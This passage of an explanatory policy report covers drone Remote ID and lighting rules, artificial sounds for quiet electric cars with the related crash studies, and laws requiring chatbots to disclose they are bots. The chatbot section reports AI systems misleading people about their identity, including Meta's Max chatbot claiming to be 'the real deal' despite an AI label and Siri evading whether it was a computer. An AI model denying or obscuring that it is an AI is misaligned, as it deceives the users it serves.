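| Start date for operators | 16 September 2023, with leniency until 16 March 2024 | 1 January 2024 |

The operator number that European drones send belongs to a person or company, not to an individual drone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an operator as anyone who operates one or more drones, so a delivery firm's whole fleet can share a number. When the operator enters the number, the drone's software checks that the full string is consistent and reports an error if it isn't.

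Neither system lets a bystander look up a name. The FAA compares Remote ID to a number plate that everyone can see but only certain bodies can trace.

The American start date slipped because, the FAA said, compliance might "prove difficult or impossible" for many operators in the time available. Current compliance is hard to measure with Remote ID receivers alone, because they pick up only the drones that broadcast. Finding the others takes radar, cameras or human observers. A Remote ID signal is also easier to fake than a lamp. Hobbyists have published software that makes a cheap circuit board transmit as several non-existent drones at once. Both sets of rules require tamper-resistant equipment, but that does little to stop a transmitter that was never part of a drone.

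### The green flashing light

Reading Remote ID requires a phone and an app, but for night flights the EU added a status signal that people can see unaided. The regulation requires a class C1 drone to have at least one green flashing light so that "a person on the ground" can tell it from a manned aircraft. The 2020 amending regulation, also on EUR-Lex, gives the same reason in its preamble. The requirement to switch the light on took effect on 1 July 2022, according to Imibo's *Regulation 2019/947*, a summary of the rules.

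In the United States, by contrast, what matters is whether other pilots would see a drone's light (Unmanned Aerial Online, 2026). Until 2021 the FAA required a waiver for routine night flights by small drones, and allowed flights at twilight only with anti-collision lighting visible for three statute miles (4.8 km). A proposal to allow routine night flights (Federal Register, 2019) led to a rule that kept the three-mile standard and added a flash rate sufficient to avoid a collision, but set no colour. Someone on the ground who sees an American drone's white strobe can therefore tell that something is flying there, but may be unable to distinguish it from a distant aeroplane.

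A weakness of the European signal, a flashing green light, is that aeroplanes already use green. Under the 2020 draft of a lighting standard, set out in *Luft- und Raumfahrt* (2026) from CEN, the European standards body, manufacturers must use aviation red, green and white, with colour limits taken from the specification for light aeroplanes. A drone's green light may therefore be the same colour as the one on an aeroplane's right wingtip and differ only in that it flashes. From several miles away, an aeroplane seen from its right looks fairly similar, because it shows a steady green light and a flashing white one close together. The draft includes tests of distance, angle and flash rate. CEN submitted the standard to a formal vote in April 2026, nearly four years after operators had to start using the light.

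Britain brought in the same duty on 1 January 2026 for its Open Category, which covers low-risk flights. The UK CAA's *Flying at night in the Open Category* says that the regulations set no minimum brightness, flash rate or viewing angle. The pilot must fit a light if the drone has none, and must keep the light on throughout the flight.

This caused trouble for the lightest drones, according to *C0 drones green flashing light at night*, by the retailer heliguy. The Mini 5 Pro has green lights, but they go out when the camera is recording. Adding a separate light would push the drone over 250 grams, and its owner would then have to fly far from people. Heliguy reports that, after a policy review, the aviation authority decided that such drones could fly at night without a light on all the time. Owners no longer have to choose between filming at night and flying near people, but some of the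 drones most likely to fly near people no longer have to show the signal continuously.

### What the police could look up

GAO interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone industry groups between 2022 and 2024. The local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID, and one said the technology could help but that it did not know how to use it. The sample was too small to represent all American police, but any officer who had received a drone's number had to send it to one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. The FAA estimated that Americans owned about 2.4 million drones at the end of 2022. The agents usually answered within 48 hours, but few of those drones can stay in the air for even one hour.

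All seven police agencies that commented on the arrangement told GAO that it would seriously delay a response. One big-city force had expected to search the register directly once the rule took effect, but found that it could not.

The FAA has since built a search tool called DiSCVR, which takes a serial number, registration number or location and returns any matching records. GAO marked its recommendation on this tool as carried out in January 2026, and the one on support for local police in April. Access has grown slowly, and Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR* reports that the tool was active at 25 of the 78 regional centres through which police are meant to use it. Most forces still have to ask someone else to run the search. The tool does not detect drones, and the FAA warns that a search with no result does not show that a drone is flying illegally.

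### The lights over New Jersey

In November 2024 people in northern New Jersey began reporting large drones at night, some of them near a military site. The reports spread to neighbouring states, and within weeks the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips. Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* noted that local authorities still could not access the registration database directly, nearly a year after drones had to start broadcasting.

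Faster lookups would have settled only some of the reports. On 16 December the FBI, the FAA and the departments of defence and homeland security said that the tips had produced about 100 leads worth pursuing. They concluded that people had seen lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, as well as aeroplanes, helicopters and stars that they mistook for drones. Larry Hogan, a former governor of Maryland, posted a video of what he described as dozens of large drones above his house, but some of the lights were the constellation Orion. In January 2025 the White House said that the FAA had authorized many of the drones for research and other purposes.

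The aeroplanes were presumably showing the red, green and white lights that pilots have used for a century, but nobody had ever taught the public to read them. An airliner flying straight towards an observer seems to hover, and a person who doesn't know what the colours mean has little else to go on. The mistakes were dangerous. The FBI's Newark office and the state police warned that people were pointing lasers at piloted aircraft they had mistaken for drones.

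Most residents had a phone that could have helped. A flight-tracking app would have named most of the airliners, and a Remote ID app would have shown nearby drones that were broadcasting. But when no Remote ID signal appears, a worried observer may well take that as proof that the light is a drone with something to hide, though it is almost always an ordinary aircraft. In an invented example where 10 of 100 moving lights within range are drones and nine of those broadcast, only one of the 91 lights without Remote ID is a drone.

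### Privacy and the pilot's position

Many drone operators objected to Remote ID because it reveals their location to strangers. Tyler Brennan, whose company sells racing drones, argued in court that the rule amounted to a search without a warrant. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), reasoning that people who fly drones in the open can't reasonably expect their location during the flight to be private.

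Regulators reply that a drone can be identified publicly without revealing who registered it. The phone shows a serial number, while the name and address stay in a register that only authorized officials can search. Autonomy Global notes that the FAA restricted DiSCVR to law enforcement partly because the records include children. A session ID, which changes with each flight, would also prevent people from building up a history of one drone from its broadcasts. GAO says operators may be able to choose this option in future. Web agents that prove their identity with cryptographic keys raise the same question of who may link a key to its owner.

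Separating the two identities protects the operator's name well but causes the delays that the police complained about. It doesn't hide the pilot's location, which was the main complaint. An angry neighbour with a phone can still find the pilot and start an argument without knowing the pilot's name. A module that sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position helps a little, but the two places are often close together because the rules require the pilot to keep the drone in sight.

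### Right of way beyond the pilot's sight

Most American drones still have to stay where their pilots can see them. A proposed rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond that range. The law gives the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. The White House office that reviews regulations received it on 10 July and still had it when Ryan (2026) published *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December.

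FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that these drones would need lighting and would have to broadcast Remote ID. The bigger change concerns who gives way. As FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) sets out, the drone would have priority over a manned aircraft unless one of four things is true:

- The manned aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device.
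- The encounter takes place in the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- The manned aircraft is taking off or landing.
- The aircraft are over the most densely populated kind of area.

Elsewhere, a pilot would have priority only while sending a signal. This is close to the reverse of the IMO's position that an autonomous ship has no privilege over other ships. The FAA's practical reason is that a drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. Detecting an aircraft that doesn't takes other equipment, such as the cameras, acoustic sensors and ground radar described in GAO's *Transforming Aviation*.

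The signals would go only one way, because the drones would not transmit ADS-B, according to a pilots' association analysis quoted in General Aviation News (2025). Their traffic management system would separate them from one another but would not connect to the technology that air traffic controllers use. The pilot of an old two-seater without ADS-B would have to give way to a drone that does not appear on any standard cockpit display. The pilot would have only the drone's lights to go by, and these would be hard to see by day, at 100 knots, against a background of fields.

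More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal mentioned right of way. Many commenters, including pilots, doubted that crews could yield to drones they could hardly see, or objected that the rule would change from one area to the next. Some wanted every low-flying aircraft to carry ADS-B or a cheaper portable device, while a smaller group thought drone operators should bear more of the cost. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on the question for two weeks. Among other things, it asked about the drawbacks of requiring portable devices to alert the pilot when they stop working. Without such an alert, a pilot whose device failed would lose the right of way without knowing it.

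## Sounds for quiet electric cars, 2003 to 2026

Unlike ships' lights or transponder codes, the artificial sound of a quiet car has to work for people with no training, some of whom can't see the car. Blind pedestrians use engine noise for direction as well as warning. At traffic lights, they listen for the surge of engines on the street beside them, which shows that the lights have changed and which way to walk. In a car park, an idling engine means a car may be about to pull out. An electric car, or a hybrid running on its battery, makes no engine noise when stationary and very little noise of any kind at walking pace.

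### How the sound became law

In the United States, the National Federation of the Blind took up the problem of quiet cars in 2003, three years after the Toyota Prius hybrid went on sale there. In one informal test, members stood in a car park listening for a Prius. After it had driven past, some asked when it was going to start. By 2010 the carmakers' associations had agreed with the Federation and the American Council of the Blind on the wording of a bill, and Congress passed it that December as the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act.

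The Act made the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, responsible for writing a standard. According to NHTSA's summary, the Act calls for a sound that is "recognizable as a motor vehicle in operation" and lets blind and other pedestrians detect electric and hybrid cars at lower speeds.

Japan's transport ministry had moved first, issuing a voluntary guideline in January 2010 for acoustic vehicle alerting systems (AVAS), which make an artificial sound when a quiet car travels at low speed. The guideline recommended a continuous sound that suggests a moving vehicle, and ruled out sirens, chimes, melodies and animal noises. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted similar guidelines in 2011 and later made them binding in Regulation 138, which took effect in October 2016.

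The EU set its own requirement in Regulation 540/2014, a law meant mainly to make vehicles quieter. Carmakers had to fit an AVAS to newly approved models from July 2019 and to all new electric and hybrid cars from July 2021. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing that law (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). According to DEİK, a Turkish business council, the EU rules had diverged from the UN rules, and only the UN rules would remain from 1 July 2027.

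NHTSA published its standard, FMVSS 141, in December 2016, almost three years after its legal deadline. Carmakers then won two delays, the second after an emergency petition about supply problems during the pandemic, so the standard did not apply in full until March 2021. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 113/00* (2024), which follows the UN regulation, began to apply in November 2025.

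### What the rules specify

The two main texts are *Regulation No 138* (2017) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, and NHTSA's *Standard No. 141; Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2018). Both give sound levels in dB(A), decibels weighted to match human hearing. Adding 3 dB doubles a sound's energy, and adding about 10 dB makes it seem twice as loud. Both texts divide the audible range into one-third octave bands, each four semitones wide.

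| | UN Regulation 138 | US standard FMVSS 141 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | Above 0 to 20 km/h, and reversing | Standstill to 30 km/h, and reversing |
| Minimum level | 50 dB(A) at 10 km/h, 56 at 20 km/h, 47 reversing | For a two-band sound: 44 dB(A) below 10 km/h, 51 from 10, 57 from 20, 62 at 30, 48 reversing |
| Maximum level | 75 dB(A) going forward; amendments of 2025 apply the same limit to reversing | None |
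| Frequency bands | At least two between 160 and 5,000 Hz, one of them no higher than 1,600 Hz | Four non-adjacent bands between 315 and 5,000 Hz, or two between 315 and 3,150 Hz |
| Sign of acceleration | At least one tone rises in pitch by an average of 0.8% or more per km/h, from 5 to 20 km/h | Volume rises by at least 3 dB from standstill to 10 km/h, from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 |
| Standstill | Sound optional | Sound required unless the car is parked |
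| Off-switch | Allowed in 2016, banned by a 2017 amendment | Banned by the 2010 Act |
| Choice of sound | Driver may pick from approved sounds that the maker offers | Same sound on every car of one make, model, year, body type and trim |

At 10 and 20 km/h, the American and European minimum sound levels are within a decibel. The rules differ more at the ends of the speed range. An American electric car waiting at a red light has to make a sound, while a European one may stay silent. Blind pedestrians listen for traffic about to move, which works better with the American car.

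Both texts require sound in several bands because other noise hides sounds of similar pitch. A lorry's rumble can cover a low hum but leave a higher tone audible. But many older people hear high tones poorly, which is a reason for the UN to require a band at or below 1,600 Hz.

The UN's pitch rule is meant to make an electric car's sound rise as the car speeds up, as a revving engine's does. A tone of 500 Hz at 5 km/h must rise to about 560 Hz at 20 km/h, or nearly two semitones. Under hard acceleration (2 metres per second squared), the pitch climbs by about a semitone each second. Under gentle acceleration (0.6 metres per second squared), it climbs by only a third of a semitone each second, which a pedestrian could easily miss.

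The blind organizations' main objection to the first UN text was that it let carmakers fit a button to pause the sound, along with a warning in the owner's manual to use it only when there were certainly no pedestrians nearby. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the World Blind Union raised concerns and the UN group extended its work to address them. An amendment the next year stopped drivers from switching the sound off.

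### Why there is no single sound

Regulators fixed the properties of the sound that let people hear an electric car and follow its movement. Carmakers, who wanted sounds that suited their brands, were free to choose the rest. Regulators had no single sound to copy, because vehicles have never shared one. Pedestrians recognize a diesel bus, a moped and a sports car even though they sound quite different, and they don't need to know a car's make when they step off a kerb. A lamp that means "software is driving", by contrast, needs one agreed colour.

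EU law adds that the sound should resemble that of a combustion car of the same category. The argument for imitation is that people have heard engines in traffic for a century and already know what the sound means, whereas they would have to learn the meaning of a marker lamp. Imitation also avoids the base-rate problem that makes a new signal for a rare thing unreliable. When the first electric car with an AVAS appeared, millions of combustion cars already made a similar noise, and nearly everything that sounded like a vehicle was one.

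An imitation of engine noise, however, can only signal what the original did, that a vehicle is present. That is often enough for a pedestrian's immediate purpose, and it is why the convention could spread without a public campaign. Imitation would not help regulators looking for a sound that means "no human driver", because no such sound exists to copy.

The engine sound that these systems imitate may also disappear. Children who grow up among electric cars will learn what a car sounds like mainly from AVAS loudspeakers, and the sounds on sale are already diverging. Renault commissioned one from the electronic musician Jean-Michel Jarre, and Fiat based one on Nino Rota's music for the film *Amarcord*. If carmakers continue this way, the next generation will have to recognize cars by a looser category of sounds than engine noise.

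Neither regulation tests whether people recognize the sounds, so a sound can pass every test and still confuse pedestrians. The stated purpose of FMVSS 141 is to help pedestrians detect and recognize these cars, but its requirements cover only sound levels, frequency bands, changes in volume and sameness between cars. NHTSA considered having a jury of listeners judge synthetic sounds, an option listed in the contents of its proposed rule, *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles*. Using microphones instead is understandable because their readings are the same in every laboratory, while a jury's judgments may differ.

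#### Driver-selectable sounds and the Boombox

The 2010 Act allows a carmaker to fit "one or more" sounds but requires the same set on every car of a model. NHTSA first interpreted this to mean one sound for each version of a model, and carmakers asked for more freedom. In 2018, the agency responded to three petitioners who had requested six changes in total. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 141* granted four, denied one and sought public comment on the sixth, which would let drivers choose among several sounds.

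Carmakers argued that owners would accept the sound more readily if they could choose it. Organizations of blind people replied that pedestrians would have more sounds to learn and would not know which to expect. In 2019 NHTSA proposed to lift the limit on the choice of sounds. It dropped the proposal in July 2022, citing a lack of supporting data, and its *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2022) only corrected how testers measure background noise.

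Since 2016, the UN regulation has allowed a car model to have more than one sound, provided that each sound passes the tests on its own. Researchers could compare places that allow this with places that allow only one sound per model, but the difference may be too small to find in crash figures. Pedestrians in both already hear dozens of models, so giving each model three sounds instead of one adds less variety than it might seem.

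In December 2020 Tesla released Boombox, a feature that let drivers play recordings, such as a bleating goat or ice-cream van music, through the car's outside loudspeaker. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 579,000 cars in the United States because the recordings could drown out the required warning sound while the car was moving. A software update disabled Boombox whenever the car was in drive, neutral or reverse. Two months later Tesla issued a second recall, of about 595,000 cars, because Boombox still worked when a car drove itself to its owner with nobody inside.

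These cars still made the pedestrian sound, but Boombox could make it harder to hear. This resembles the offence in Rule 20 of the ships' code, which forbids any light that makes the prescribed lights harder to see. The recall also shows that a software update can break a signal on half a million cars at once, and that another can repair it without anyone visiting a garage.

### What listeners can hear

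In an early NHTSA study, published in 2010, 48 blind people listened to recordings of hybrids and combustion cars and pressed a button when they heard one coming. They generally noticed the hybrids later. But when the cars were slowing down, they noticed the Prius sooner because its motor gave off a high whine as it recovered energy from braking, which shows that a sound can be useful without being loud if little else on the street resembles it.

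The best test of the present rules comes from the German insurers' accident research unit, UDV. For UDV's *Perception of electric vehicles with AVAS*, researchers recorded a Kia Rio with a combustion engine and an electric Kia e-Niro with its AVAS on and off. The cars drove past at a constant 10, 20, 30 or 40 km/h, or accelerated at 0.6 or 2.0 metres per second squared. Sixty-nine people with normal sight and hearing then wore virtual-reality goggles that showed the approaching car, while 16 loudspeakers around them reproduced its sound. In three experiments, they

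1. estimated when the car would reach them,
2. decided whether they would cross in front of it, and
3. judged whether it was accelerating or keeping a constant speed.

At constant speeds, the three versions of the car made hardly any difference, because participants could see the car and the sound added little. But when an electric car accelerated, they thought it would take longer to arrive than it did, especially if it accelerated hard, and their crossing decisions would more often have ended in a collision. The AVAS improved their estimates and slightly improved their crossing decisions, but both were best with the combustion car. The third experiment suggests that this was because people often failed to notice that the electric car was accelerating when it had no AVAS. They noticed significantly more often with AVAS, and most often with the combustion car.

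Pedestrians can be in danger if they don't notice that a car is accelerating. In a hypothetical case, a car is 20 metres away and moving at 10 km/h when the driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A pedestrian who assumes a steady speed expects the car in 7.2 seconds, but it arrives in 3.3. Crossing a six-metre street takes between four and five seconds, so the pedestrian is still in the road. The car passes 20 km/h after only 1.4 seconds, and the UN rule doesn't require a sound above that speed.

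Regulators chose 20 km/h because they assumed that tyre noise drowns out the engine above that speed. The Kia's AVAS stayed on up to 28 km/h, and UDV found that it still improved estimates above 20 km/h, so the assumption seems wrong for accelerating cars. UDV wants the rules to cover a wider range of speeds, make acceleration audible and include accelerating cars in the official tests, which use only constant speeds. The American rule already applies up to 30 km/h, but its 3 dB steps also depend on speed, and testers measure them at constant speeds.

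The experiments used one electric car model and only sighted participants. The finding that AVAS makes little difference at constant speed probably doesn't hold for blind pedestrians, who can't rely on seeing the car.

Street noise makes these sounds harder to hear. In the open, sound drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Testers measure the UN minimum two metres from the car's path, so a car that emits 56 dB(A) there gives about 44 dB(A) at eight metres and 38 at 16. A quiet residential street may have a background of 40 to 45 dB(A). A car at 20 km/h would rise above that background somewhere between eight and 16 metres away, roughly one and a half to three seconds before it arrives. Next to a main road with a background of 65 dB(A), a pedestrian may hear nothing until the car is alongside, though the traffic would also drown out a quiet petrol car.

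People also have trouble locating several electric cars at once by sound. In 2025 Leon Müller, Jens Forssén and Wolfgang Kropp, acousticians at Chalmers University in Sweden, seated 52 listeners inside a ring of loudspeakers and asked them to point out where vehicles were while a recording of a quiet car park played in the background. Listeners found a combustion engine easiest to locate and a two-tone AVAS signal hardest. When three cars emitted the same two-tone signal, no listener located all of them in the ten seconds allowed. Official tests measure one car at a time, so a sound that meets the minimum can still be too hard to locate in a car park full of electric cars. The result is also a reason to allow some variety in the sounds, since identical ones blend together.

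### Do quiet cars hit more pedestrians?

NHTSA published the first large study in 2009, using police records of crashes in 12 states. Pedestrians were involved in 0.9% of crashes among 8,387 hybrids and 0.6% among 559,703 combustion cars. In slow manoeuvres, such as reversing or leaving a parking space, the hybrids were about twice as likely to have hit a pedestrian. A follow-up study in 2011 covered 24,297 hybrids from 16 states and found that their odds of a pedestrian crash were 1.35 times those of combustion cars.

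Both American studies measured pedestrian crashes as a share of all crashes because they lacked mileage data for each type of car. Hybrids driven mostly in town have few motorway crashes, so pedestrian crashes make up a larger share of their total even if everyone can hear them.

In 2024 Edwards, Moore and Higgins compared pedestrian injuries per mile driven in *Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero*. They used British police records for 2013 to 2017 and estimated each type of car's mileage from the number registered and a national travel survey. Electric and hybrid cars injured 5.16 pedestrians per 100 million miles and combustion cars 2.40, a ratio of 2.15. Using a regression, they estimated a ratio of about three in towns and found no clear difference in the countryside. They suggested that background noise in towns makes quiet cars harder to hear.

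Police records lacked the engine type for 24% of the casualties. When Edwards and colleagues assumed that combustion cars had caused all of these, the ratio fell to 1.63, so the missing data cannot explain the whole gap.

A year later, *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (Wadud, 2025) seemed to contradict this. Zia Wadud, of the University of Leeds, used 2019 to 2023 data from the same police database but separated battery-electric cars from hybrids. Electric cars injured 57.8 pedestrians per billion miles and combustion cars 58.9, a ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.08). Hybrids injured 120.1, about twice as many as either. Pedestrians hit by electric cars were no more likely to be severely injured than those hit by combustion cars, despite the extra weight of the battery.

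The two British studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. In 2017 Britain had about ten hybrids for every electric car, so the earlier result is mostly about hybrids. In Wadud's figures for 2014 to 2018, the rate for hybrids was 2.7 times the rate for combustion cars, a higher ratio than Edwards and colleagues found. The main change between the studies is that battery-electric cars became common enough to count separately.

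Quietness alone doesn't explain why hybrids have such a high casualty rate, since they are no quieter than electric cars and often run on petrol. Wadud points to taxis and minicabs, whose British drivers favour hybrids, drive three or four times as far as private motorists and do most of it in towns. But he assumes that hybrids cover the average distance for all cars, which makes their casualty rate per mile look too high. If 200 out of 1,000 hybrids were minicabs covering 40,000 miles a year and the rest covered 10,000, together they would drive 16 million miles. A researcher who assumed 10,000 miles for every car would count only 10 million and overstate the casualty rate by 60%, even if quietness had no effect.

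The same weakness may affect the 2024 study, which counted pedestrians hit by taxis but took its mileage from a household survey. City driving matters even more, because Edwards and colleagues found that casualty rates per mile were about nine times higher in urban areas than in rural ones. They allowed for this by analysing urban and rural areas separately, but "urban" includes both suburban avenues and streets full of people leaving pubs, where minicabs do much of their business.

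Mileage estimates are generally uncertain. For combustion cars, the 2024 study by Edwards and colleagues found 24 casualties per billion miles, while Wadud found 74 for nearly the same years. Most of the gap comes from the distances. Edwards and colleagues estimate that combustion cars drove almost 3 trillion miles in five years, while Wadud's figures imply about 1.25 trillion. Some also comes from casualties with no recorded engine type, which Edwards and colleagues left out and Wadud divided proportionally among the types. If the mileage error is proportionally the same for every type of car, it cancels out of the ratios between their casualty rates, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the rates.

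#### Whether AVAS made the difference

The 2024 study covers years before Britain required AVAS, and the Leeds study covers years after the requirement began, so AVAS might explain the improvement. Wadud's yearly rates can help test this explanation.

| Pedestrian casualties per billion miles | Electric | Hybrid | Combustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 137 | 202 | 74 |
| 2019 | 84 | 182 | 64 |
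| 2020 | 57 | 127 | 58 |
| 2021 | 51 | 119 | 56 |
| 2022 | 57 | 118 | 59 |
| 2023 | 58 | 99 | 57 |

Between the two five-year periods, the rate fell by 58% for electric cars, 40% for hybrids and 20% for combustion cars. Wadud concludes that the rule "likely contributed", but warns that the early figures for electric cars are volatile and that firm conclusions are not possible.

The timing doesn't fit well with AVAS having caused the fall in casualty rates. Most of the fall for electric cars came in 2019 and 2020, when carmakers could still sell older models without AVAS. The number of electric cars then grew from 292,000 at the end of 2021 to 806,000 two years later. Nearly all the added cars had AVAS, yet the casualty rate rose slightly. Hybrids had their steepest fall in 2020, far too fast for a device fitted only to new cars. The pandemic, which kept many minicabs off the road, is a more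 likely cause. The data don't show that AVAS has an effect, but they don't rule one out, since some carmakers fitted it before they had to and the pandemic disturbed all the figures.

Newer cars also have automatic braking for pedestrians, and electric cars are on average much newer than the rest. Their automatic braking might therefore offset the danger of their quietness. Wadud thinks something like this is plausible. If so, quietness would still add a risk despite the equal rates, and a better sound could reduce it.

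None of these four studies isolates the effect of AVAS. To do so, a study would compare cars of the same model built just before and just after the maker added the sound. It would also separate crashes below 20 km/h, when the sound is on, from those at higher speeds, when it usually isn't. Wadud recommends comparing crashes by speed, but the British records contain speed limits, not the cars' actual speeds.

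Older quiet cars are a problem for pedestrians as well as researchers, because the rules do not apply to cars already on the road, and a Prius from 2010 may run for years. As more quiet cars make a sound, the remaining silent ones will surprise people more. Phil Edwards, quoted in Mulach's *EVs, hybrids more likely to hit pedestrians with a key catch*, said that fitting the devices to older electric cars would be "a good start".

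Australia's government expects its rule to prevent 68 deaths, 2,675 serious injuries and 2,962 minor ones by 2060, Mulach reports. The Australian Government (2024) modelled 15 years of regulation followed by 20 more years in which the cars stay in use, so the forecast amounts to about two deaths prevented a year. Any such model has to assume how much extra risk a quiet car carries and how much of that risk the sound removes. The British studies disagree about the extra risk and have not measured how much the sound reduces it.

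### The objection to more noise

Quiet was one of the attractions of electric cars. Traffic noise disturbs sleep and raises the risk of heart disease. It reaches everyone who lives on a street, whereas an acoustic vehicle alerting system (AVAS) helps only the few people about to walk into a car's path.

The European Commission has pressed this point at the UN since 2024. Its *Proposal for amendment for the sensitive fixation of the AVAS sound pressure* (2024) would limit the sound to what is strictly necessary for safety. The Commission wanted to require the sound up to 30 km/h, ban it above that speed, raise the minimum levels at low speed and lower the maximum ones. Japan asked for scientific evidence, and Italy asked for an analysis of the environmental costs and benefits.

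The usual reply is that the required sound is modest. At 20 km/h, a car can comply with 56 dB(A) at two metres, about as loud as a conversation. The requirement ends at the speed where tyre noise starts to dominate, so AVAS adds no noise on fast roads. Blind pedestrians also have no substitute for hearing the car. The original UN text mentioned silent alternatives as a future possibility, such as systems that detect pedestrians. Automatic braking may save someone who has already stepped into the road, but it can't help them decide when to cross.

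This reply justifies the minimum better than the maximum. At 20 km/h the UN maximum is 19 dB above the minimum, so a carmaker may fit a sound that seems nearly four times as loud as necessary. The Commission's proposal to raise the minimum and lower the maximum would give blind pedestrians a more reliable signal and residents a quieter street. The World Blind Union might still object to the ban above 30 km/h. UNECE's *UN R138* (2024) reports that the Union's representative, at a UN meeting earlier in 2024, welcomed the option of a sound above 20 km/h and at standstill.

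Some electric car sounds have little to do with safety. In January 2026 a UN working group discussed rules for "enhanced exterior sound", an optional extra that a driver might use to make an electric car sound sportier. Under the draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R51* (2026), the feature would stay off unless the driver deliberately switched it on, and below 20 km/h it would have to stay within the AVAS limits.

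Safety sounds can be more irritating than they need to be. In 2025, people living beside charging lots in Santa Monica, California, complained about Waymo's driverless taxis, which beeped through the night as they reversed. The American standard requires a sound in reverse, but a soft hiss spread over four frequency bands could meet it as well as a beep.

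## Laws that make chatbots say what they are, 2016 to 2026

A chatbot can identify itself in a sentence that people already understand, so it needs no special colour or sound. Lawmakers had to decide which bots must use the sentence, when it must appear, and who is responsible if it is left out.

### Red flags and shibboleths

In 1865 the British Parliament required a person to walk with a red flag in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, proposed a similar law for AI, named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing. It would require designers to make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction.

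Walsh compared the first part to a 2004 California law requiring toy guns displayed in public to be clear or brightly coloured, so that police don't mistake them for real ones. The second part applied even when the other party was software, since a person who sends a bot to haggle over a car would want a dealer's bot to identify itself as one. When Walsh asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. Few people mistook Siri for a human in 2015, but he thought the answer set a dangerous precedent. He accepted that a society used to AI might repeal his law, just as Parliament had dropped the red flag requirement by 1896.

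In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, an assistant that makes phone calls for its user, booking a haircut and a restaurant table. Duplex said "um" like a person, and the staff who answered apparently did not realize they were talking to software. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and that within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product.

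In Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), seven Stanford researchers, including a sitting justice of California's Supreme Court, suggested instead that an autonomous AI should have to identify itself only when a person or another machine asks. It would answer with a cryptographic token, hard-to-forge data that identifies the product and, for systems that learn, their ownership and training history. A token gives a court something definite to check, but people on the phone can't read one without software. And because the rule depends on asking, it protects only people who already suspect something.

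The researchers also worried that people might pose as bots to escape blame. One of their own examples shows that it is hard to recognize a person as well as a bot. They cite a 2019 *New York Times* test in which a caller from Google's Duplex service, who claimed to be Irish, denied being a robot. The newspaper reported that he was telling the truth, because Google used call-centre workers for some Duplex calls.

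### California's bot law of 2018

California was the first American state to legislate. The bill's first version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), covered any undisclosed bot whose user meant to mislead people. It also required online platforms to take reports of such bots, respond to them quickly and send regular figures to the state's Attorney General. Lawmakers dropped the platform duties and narrowed the rest. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, people break the law only if they use a bot online and

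1. intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity,
2. do so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message, and
3. aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes the liability, and honest content seems to remove it too. For example, a bot that poses as a student and truthfully recommends a cheap laptop hides its identity but does not deceive anyone about the laptop.

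California's bot law took effect on 1 July 2019. According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), it defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions are not taken by a person. An account whose owner writes half the posts would probably fall outside that definition. The law exempts companies that provide services to online platforms, such as web hosts.

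Enforcement of California's bot law looked weak from the start. The law sets no penalty of its own and gives deceived people no right to sue, although Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs might try the state's general law on unfair competition. ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' publication, found that the only hint in the legislative history about who would enforce the law was a committee's estimate of costs in the tens of thousands of dollars. Six years after the law took effect, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) set out the case for a stronger version without citing any action under the old one.

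The committee cited tests by the magazine *WIRED*. Meta had released a chatbot called Max, modelled on the chef Roy Choi, with the words "AI by Meta" under its picture. Asked whether it was an AI, Max contradicted the label, answering, "I'm the real deal, baby!" California's AB 410 would have required a bot to disclose what it is in its first message, answer truthfully when asked and never mislead people about its identity, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but it stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025.

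### The American laws since 2025

Other states first wrote rules for commerce, as California had, but left out California's demanding test of intent. New York then began a series of laws on companion chatbots, which maintain something like a friendship or romance with the user. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compares 12 of these laws. All 12 require disclosure and a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide or self-harm, and most add protections for children.

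The table shows the rules for adult users. "If misleading" means the duty applies only when a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human.

| Law and start date | Bots covered | Trigger | Timing | Ban on claiming to be human | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 226, May 2025 | Generative AI in consumer sales and regulated professions | On clear request; always in high-risk professional services | When asked; at the start for professionals | No separate ban | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
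| Maine, September 2025 | Any bot in trade with consumers | If misleading | Not specified | No separate ban | Those of the state's unfair trade law |
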